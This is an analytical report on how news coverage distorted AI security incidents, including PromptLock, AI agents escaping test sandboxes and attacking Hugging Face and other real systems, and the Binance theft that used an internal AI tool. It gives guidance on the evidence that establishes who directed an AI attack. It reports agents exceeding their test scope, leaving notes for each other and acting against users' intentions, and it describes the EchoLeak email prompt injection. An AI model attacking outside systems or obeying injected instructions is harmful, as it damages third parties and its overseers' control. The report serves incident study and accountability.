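The correction appeared in stages. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the program's origin two days after its announcement. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is dated 2 September. ESET updated its post on 3 September, eight days after the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its article on 5 September, below the original account of a "world-first".

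Some outlets ran the correction as a separate story, such as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. But even a correction could repeat the error. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* says that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild", then reports that ESET had told CyberScoop at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept.

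Without readership figures, we can't tell how many people saw the first story and missed the second. But a note at the bottom of an old article reaches only people who go back to it. Raz also told CyberScoop that presenting the program as in the wild, which was false, "really made coverage widespread".

ESET maintains that its findings "remain valid" and that PromptLock is the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The second claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but most readers would assume that a "case" of ransomware has a victim. The NYU team also claimed a first for its work, so neither side had much reason to stop using the word "first".

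Despite the correction, AI-assisted extortion was real at the time. Anthropic's report on a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations came out the day after ESET's announcement, and Infosecurity Magazine covered both in one article. The magazine made clear that only the criminal's campaign was a real attack, but its readers didn't learn until 5 September that PromptLock came from a university.

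### Where the distortions come from

Limited space doesn't fully explain why some headlines left out context. Semafor's nine-word headline includes the security test, while DW's ten-word headline doesn't. Fortune's full headline has 27 words, enough room for a more useful detail than "secretly". Anthropic's own heading for the Mythos episode, "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape", includes the fact that the escape was requested and is only nine words long.

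Words that suggest a human state of mind also cause trouble, and reporters often get them from the developers. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation, and OpenAI used the word "hyperfocused". Such words are hard to avoid when software plans and adapts, and a phrase like "the system produced an output associated with" wouldn't help readers. They become a problem when a report presents a word chosen for convenience as a finding. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic explained that it used "recklessness" loosely and did not generally mean it to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. Landymore put the word in the headline and quoted Anthropic's definition, but left out that warning.

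Another option is to make the company the subject of the sentence. Willison (2026) wrote that "OpenAI accidentally exploited Hugging Face" after a model it was testing got out of its sandbox. This wording names the responsible organisation and still describes what the model did, although "accidentally" again fits the company better than the agents.

On the first day, reporters also had little except OpenAI's statement. Kahn and Forlini reported in Fortune that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company. The August report showed that this was wrong, though it was a natural reading of OpenAI's post. Some quotes that seemed to come from separate sources also came from that post. Fortune quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, for example, but he had provided that statement for OpenAI's post.

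Nearly everyone quoted stood to gain from a particular version of events. OpenAI's post called its models' abilities "state-of-the-art" and invited security teams to apply for access to them. Anthropic ended its July report with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, concluded that defenders need open models. CRN, which writes for companies that sell technology services, quoted an executive at one of them calling for stricter isolation.

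Critics of AI development also found support for views they already held. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Fortune that AI models are "ultimately uncontrollable", a far broader claim than one incident could establish. Representative Greg Casar called the break-in "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory safety testing and disclosure. A badly contained test would justify his proposal whether or not the models went rogue. These interests help predict which details a speaker will leave out, but they don't make a claim false.

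### When "misconfiguration" hides what the model chose

Coverage can also err in the other direction by blaming everything on the setup. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, began by reporting that Anthropic blamed "misconfigured third-party testing environments". This accurately summarized Anthropic's position, but a misconfiguration can only leave a connection open. Someone or something still has to choose a company, guess its passwords and download its users' data.

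Security specialists have good reason to concentrate on the setup, since it is the part they can fix. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for Sophos, McKerchar argued that the incidents were more about containment than about an attacker. Sophos sells security products, so this conclusion also suits its business. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise contrasted the "memorable headline" of the Hugging Face case with older lessons, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code. The advice is sound, but McKerchar's title is wrong about one of the three models. According to Anthropic's own July account, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped the attack for that reason.

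That July account also shows how a company can oversimplify its own evidence. In the detailed section, Anthropic reported that in two of the four runs the model had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In its conclusions, Anthropic gave this reasoning as the explanation for every run in which a model had carried on after recognising a real system, including the other two. A reporter working only from the conclusions would have had no reason to doubt that explanation.

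By September, Anthropic was calling Claude's actions "misaligned", but it stressed that the models had pursued nothing beyond their exercises and had sometimes tried to stop. Readers who saw only the July coverage would have missed that change. Anthropic noted that the internet access in the UK test was deliberate.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Many critics assume that human-like language leads readers to blame the software and forget the company. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but concedes that controlled research is still needed on how much such framing matters.

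The best direct test so far found that human-like language had little effect on people's perceptions of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half of the texts used human-like language, such as a reference to how models "think", and the other half replaced it with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Among other things, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for a harm.

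The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how much people's answers changed after each version. A Bayes factor measures whether the data fit better with an effect or without one, and by how much. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing. So one reading session could change opinions, but the articles' content seemed to matter more than their verbs.

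The results from Hou and colleagues don't show that the phrase "went rogue" is harmless. They tested neutral explanations of technology, not reports of a break-in, and a single session can't show the effect of years of headlines. For language models alone, the results were inconclusive on the two outcomes that matter most here, the AI's responsibility and losing control of AI.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran another set of experiments, which changed the facts in a story about an AI that hacked bank accounts. Between 52 and 56 British and American participants read each version and rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

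| What participants read | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI did the hacking in every version, but the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI had chosen the method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. In this experiment, then, how much readers blamed the user depended heavily on who had decided to hack. A news story that leaves out an instruction to hack or a request to escape changes who seems to have made that decision.

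The number of actors in the story also affected how people judged the user's role. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. Even an accurate article that explains the model and its harness could therefore make the people involved seem less important.

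Both studies had paid online participants read invented or edited texts, and neither tested coverage of a real intrusion. The Hugging Face case also falls between Carro and Lagnado's first two versions, because people told the agents to hack but didn't choose that victim. Still, the results together suggest that leaving out the test conditions misleads readers more than a word like "rogue" does. A useful next experiment would show people reports of the same incident with and without the instruction to exploit, under both a dramatic headline and a plain one.

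### From the news into policy

On 27 July 2026, two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for new federal measures. Their *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) says "No human directed this intrusion" and calls the whole operation "self-directed by the models". It mentions the cybersecurity test but not the instruction to pursue exploitation or the reduced refusals, both of which OpenAI had disclosed six days earlier.

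The claim is true in the sense that nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target, but it is misleading if readers conclude that people had only set a harmless puzzle. CNAS was more careful than the early news reports about when OpenAI learned of the break-in, noting evidence that the company hadn't known until Hugging Face described it publicly.

The framing affects some of CNAS's proposals more than others. Its call for more alignment work is more urgent if models attack outsiders with little encouragement. CNAS also wanted mandatory incident reports and government oversight of unreleased models. The omitted facts would have strengthened the case for both, because they show that a company ran a powerful unreleased model with fewer safeguards and failed to contain it.

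According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't have inspired it. The bill would also require developers to report dangerous events, but only those that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the incident its sponsors cited could have been exempt.

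## Checking a new report: the Binance theft as an example

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The next evening, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one expert's view that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance's statement earlier that day had not mentioned AI. On 3 November, the company reported that one of its own AI tools had played a role.

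The Binance theft is good practice because AI seems to have played some part in it and very little about that part is public. A reader wants to know who set the objective, who chose the target, who decided the steps between, what the environment allowed or hid, and what record supports the account. Certain kinds of evidence would answer each question, and a reader without that evidence should conclude less.

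### Evidence to look for

The full task instructions are the best evidence of who set the objective and chose the target. They should include any standing instructions given before the task, which often contain the limits on the agent. In the UK test, for example, the published instructions show that AISI had neither allowed nor forbidden attacks on GitHub projects. A reader told only that the agent "went out of scope" wouldn't know this. Without the instructions, a reader can accept that an agent did something, but not that it did so unprompted or against orders.

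For the steps between, the most useful evidence is a log of every human message and approval, with times, alongside the agent's actions. A count alone isn't enough, as the "4-6 critical decision points" in the GTG-1002 case showed. It also matters what the person could see and whether the agent would have stopped if the person had said no. If the publisher gives no log, readers can safely take "autonomous" to mean only that nobody typed each command, but the missing log doesn't show that people secretly ran the attack.

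A list of the agent's tools, accounts and network permissions shows what the environment allowed. Testers should publish both what they meant to allow and what was actually open, because the two differed in Irregular's tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also recommends that developers record how an agent got access to each tool: whether it needed no login, used one supplied by its user or developer, or created its own account. Without that detail, a reader often can't tell whether an agent broke through a barrier or used a connection that was already open, and shouldn't rely on the word "escaped".

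The number of runs, including those in which nothing happened, is easy to overlook. An attack can produce the same headline whether it happened once in ten runs or once in ten thousand. If the report doesn't give the number of runs, readers can tell from the incident that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

Collections of incidents don't solve this problem. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and 2026. A generative AI system had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects what they collected, which includes many research demonstrations and flaws that researchers reported before anyone got hurt. It therefore doesn't show how often agent failures cause harm. Their labels also mark where information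 is missing, and readers can do the same to avoid mistaking "not reported" for "no".

Records from the victim's side can confirm that an intruder got in and what the intruder took. They are most useful when the only other account comes from the agent itself or from a company that sells the model. Until they appear, the intrusion's success is an unconfirmed claim. But these records seldom show who directed an attack, as Hugging Face found.

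An explanation of why an agent acted, such as "the model thought the target was fake", remains a hypothesis until someone reruns the agent with one condition changed. Anthropic's reruns helped overturn one such explanation.

### Matching evidence to causes

The available evidence limits which explanations a report can support. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training and the harness; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and any misleading information the agent came across; and cognitive errors, meaning visible faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Details of the tools can reveal only contextual factors, and a log of changes to the system can reveal only system factors. The model's written reasoning and its actions can help identify all three. If a company publishes only its network settings,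 it can therefore support only an explanation based on those settings, regardless of what the model did.

The paper's own example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but readers can't tell from the public advisories why the assistant complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Outsiders would need to see the logs and the model's reasoning to check that the repair addressed the right fault.

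*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this field as nascent. It cites one method that uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. If the reports leave out the reasoning and the permissions, those causes will remain unconfirmed.

### What the law and METR ask for

Developers hold much of this evidence, and the law can oblige them to hand over some of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in August 2025 that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Under the third draft of the Act's code of practice, companies that signed it would give the authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident, "as far as it is reconstructable", and an analysis of its root causes. The EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis or what information to base it on.

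The duty to report the chain of events doesn't by itself require a log of what people told the system to do or what they approved. A good account would include both, but a company could start at the first alert and leave out weeks of earlier human decisions. The reports would go to the authorities, so the public might never read them.

A duty to report serious incidents can also leave out near misses. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident a "hazard". The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May 2026 fit that description, and a break-in two months later made them public.

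METR wants more than this. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

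METR also wants investigators to interview staff. Interviews help establish what people directed, because an agent's transcript doesn't record decisions people made elsewhere. For example, the agents' reasoning would not have explained why OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts. Readers should expect only those facts from an early report, and treat any claim about motives as provisional.

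### Binance's account of the theft

In its first account, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance wrote that the incident "may" have involved one engineer's laptop, which let an attacker submit unauthorised withdrawals. A day later, its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attacker had destroyed tools and traces during the attack. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company had by then found "additional points of breach".

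The fuller account came on 3 November, in what Binance called an initial report. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, both summarise it. The steps were roughly these:

- **June:** An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade its crypto, downloaded a programming tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
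- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The coding test he downloaded contained malware.
- **20 October:** The attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October:** Working from one developer's computer with the other's stolen credentials, the attackers ran a malicious script against the service that authorises wallet transactions. They took 233 million units of a cryptocurrency called XRP in four minutes, then moved on to others. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

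### Who set the objective and chose the target

The attackers apparently spent months targeting particular employees of one company, so the choice of company was deliberate. Nothing in this account suggests that an AI decided to rob Binance.

Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, quotes the FBI's statement that North Korea "was responsible for the theft", as part of a campaign that US authorities call TraderTraitor. North Korea denies responsibility. The FBI also published the crypto addresses that held the stolen money so that other companies could block them. These addresses help people follow the money, but they don't show who controls them.

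The attribution has some other support. Elliptic and Chainalysis, two companies that trace cryptocurrency, also treat the thieves as North Korean, and researchers have warned for years about North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters. But the two companies may be relying partly on the FBI, and other criminals can copy a well-known trick. Even if the FBI is right about who was behind the theft, its statement would be true whether the attackers used no AI or an agent did nearly everything after June.

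### What the AI tool did

The public evidence about the tool is roughly one sentence, that the attackers used it with the engineer's computer to reach two other systems. At least three different events would fit that description. The attackers could have posed as the engineer and asked the tool to carry out steps they had already chosen. The tool could have held passwords or access rights that they took, in which case the model decided nothing. Or the tool could have been an agent that worked out a route after the attackers gave it a goal. An AI would have decided the steps only in the third case, and then only for one stage of a five-month operation.

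A record from 20 October would probably settle the matter if it showed what the attackers typed into the tool, what the tool did in reply and what it had permission to access. Binance may have such a record if the tool kept its logs somewhere the attackers couldn't erase. Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin mentions one, and neither names the tool or the model behind it.

The tool's permissions matter as much as the prompts. If Binance had given the tool broad access to developers' computers, people at Binance had made part of the attack possible before it began. If the tool had only narrow access and somebody got around the limits, the tool's security deserves more attention. Binance's account, as reported, doesn't show which happened.

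Some coverage gave the tool a larger role. Constantin writes at the start of the article that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets". But according to the timeline later in the same article, the hackers used the tool nine days earlier, while breaking into the developers' systems, and then reached the wallets with stolen credentials and a script.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new part of the story is that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He describes the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, as classic methods, and says none of them required a model.

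Segal seems right that these methods don't need AI, but that doesn't establish that the attackers used none of their own. They could have had a model write the recruiter's messages or the final script, and since they destroyed many of their traces, investigators may never find out.

Segal also calls this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Researchers had raised that question the year before with EchoLeak, but EchoLeak was a flaw, not a theft. Segal's company makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in warning about fake interviews, but his point about the AI tool doesn't obviously help sell that system.

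Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasized the attackers more. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he told Yahoo Finance after the theft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) describes this as "blaming AI" for the breach, but his statement is about hacking in general and gives no evidence about this case. Binance also benefits if people blame a new technology instead of asking why a few engineers' computers had access to so much money.

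The laundering afterwards could also look like the work of an AI agent. Greig reports that Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions, with money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. But Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought it was probably ordinary automation with people overseeing it. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, thinks the people moving the money are Chinese launderers who took it over from the thieves. If so, even proof of an AI agent at this stage wouldn't show that the thieves had used one to break in.

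### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About $6.3 billion left Binance's wallets | Established | Binance's figures and outside tracing of the transfers |
| North Korea was behind it | Asserted by US agencies, denied by North Korea | FBI statement; tracing firms agree |
| The attackers used a tampered tool and sham interviews | Asserted by Binance | Its report of 3 November |
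| The attackers used Binance's AI tool to reach two developers' systems | Asserted by Binance | The same report |
| The victim's AI was the only new element | Asserted by Segal | His reading of Binance's account |
| What the AI tool did, and who decided its steps | Unknown | No public prompts, permissions or logs |
| Whether the attackers used AI of their own | Unknown | No public evidence; the attackers destroyed traces |

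The amount is the easiest claim to check, because anyone can inspect transfers on a public blockchain. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that another tracing firm, TRM Labs, followed $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, an amount close to Binance's estimate.

Calling Binance's account "asserted" doesn't mean it is doubtful, since the company had little reason to invent a story in which its engineers ran malware and its own AI tool helped the thieves. But only Binance has published evidence from inside its systems, and its account grew from one laptop to several computers in five days. The account may grow again. According to *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), from the business site Makhana Mornings, it is still subject to further investigation and an independent review.

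We also can't tell how often such attacks work. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but that doesn't make the theft one success in 58 attempts. The 57 may include anything from a single scam email to a months-long operation, and Binance doesn't say how many involved an AI tool.

Nobody can rerun the whole theft, but Binance could rerun part of it by putting a copy of the AI tool on a closed network and repeating the requests from 20 October, first with the original permissions and then with narrower ones. If the tool still reached the developers' systems with those narrower permissions, its access rights would not be the main explanation.

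For now, a fair headline would be "Thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools during a $6.3 billion theft, company says". "AI steals $6.3 billion" would attribute the whole theft to AI, when the tool's use was only one poorly documented step.

### When the transcript is missing or secret

Readers will rarely get the evidence this procedure requires. Attackers don't publish their transcripts, and the Binance thieves erased what they could. The victims' staff may also withhold information. Segal points out that an engineer who ran malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet, though he doesn't claim this happened at Binance. If a company published a complete transcript of a successful intrusion, other criminals could learn from it.

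Someone other than the attacker often has a copy of the sessions. Anthropic had GTG-1002's because the group used its product, and a company that runs an internal AI tool can log what people ask of it. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

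If the Binance attackers had used a service with the 30-day rule to prepare the June attack, and nobody had noticed, the service would have deleted the record about three months before the theft. The paper therefore suggests that developers keep logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money or using people's accounts. That would help investigators but give customers somewhat less privacy.

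To avoid helping imitators, the paper recommends two levels of disclosure. The public report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and a description of its tools, while investigators could ask for the complete records. This seems workable, because most of the details that show who directed an attack are safe to publish. A publisher can release the opening instruction, the times of the human messages and the number of runs without releasing the code that exploited the flaw. Some opening instructions would be useful to imitators, especially those that trick a model into helping, but a publisher could remove the trick and still show what the attackers asked for.

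Keeping attack details secret also has a limited effect. GTG-1002's methods spread to other groups even though Anthropic never published the group's prompts or harness. Publishing them might still have done harm by making the methods spread faster.

When a report is redacted, readers have to rely on whoever saw the full record, as they did with METR's investigators at OpenAI. Publishers can help by marking each cut and giving the reason, so that readers can at least tell whether the missing part concerns the exploit or the people who ordered it.

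None of this helps when attackers download a model and run it on their own machines, because no company has the transcript. Investigators may recover fragments of it from a seized computer or a careless upload. If they don't, AI's share of the work may stay unknown, and anyone who gives a percentage should explain how they got it.
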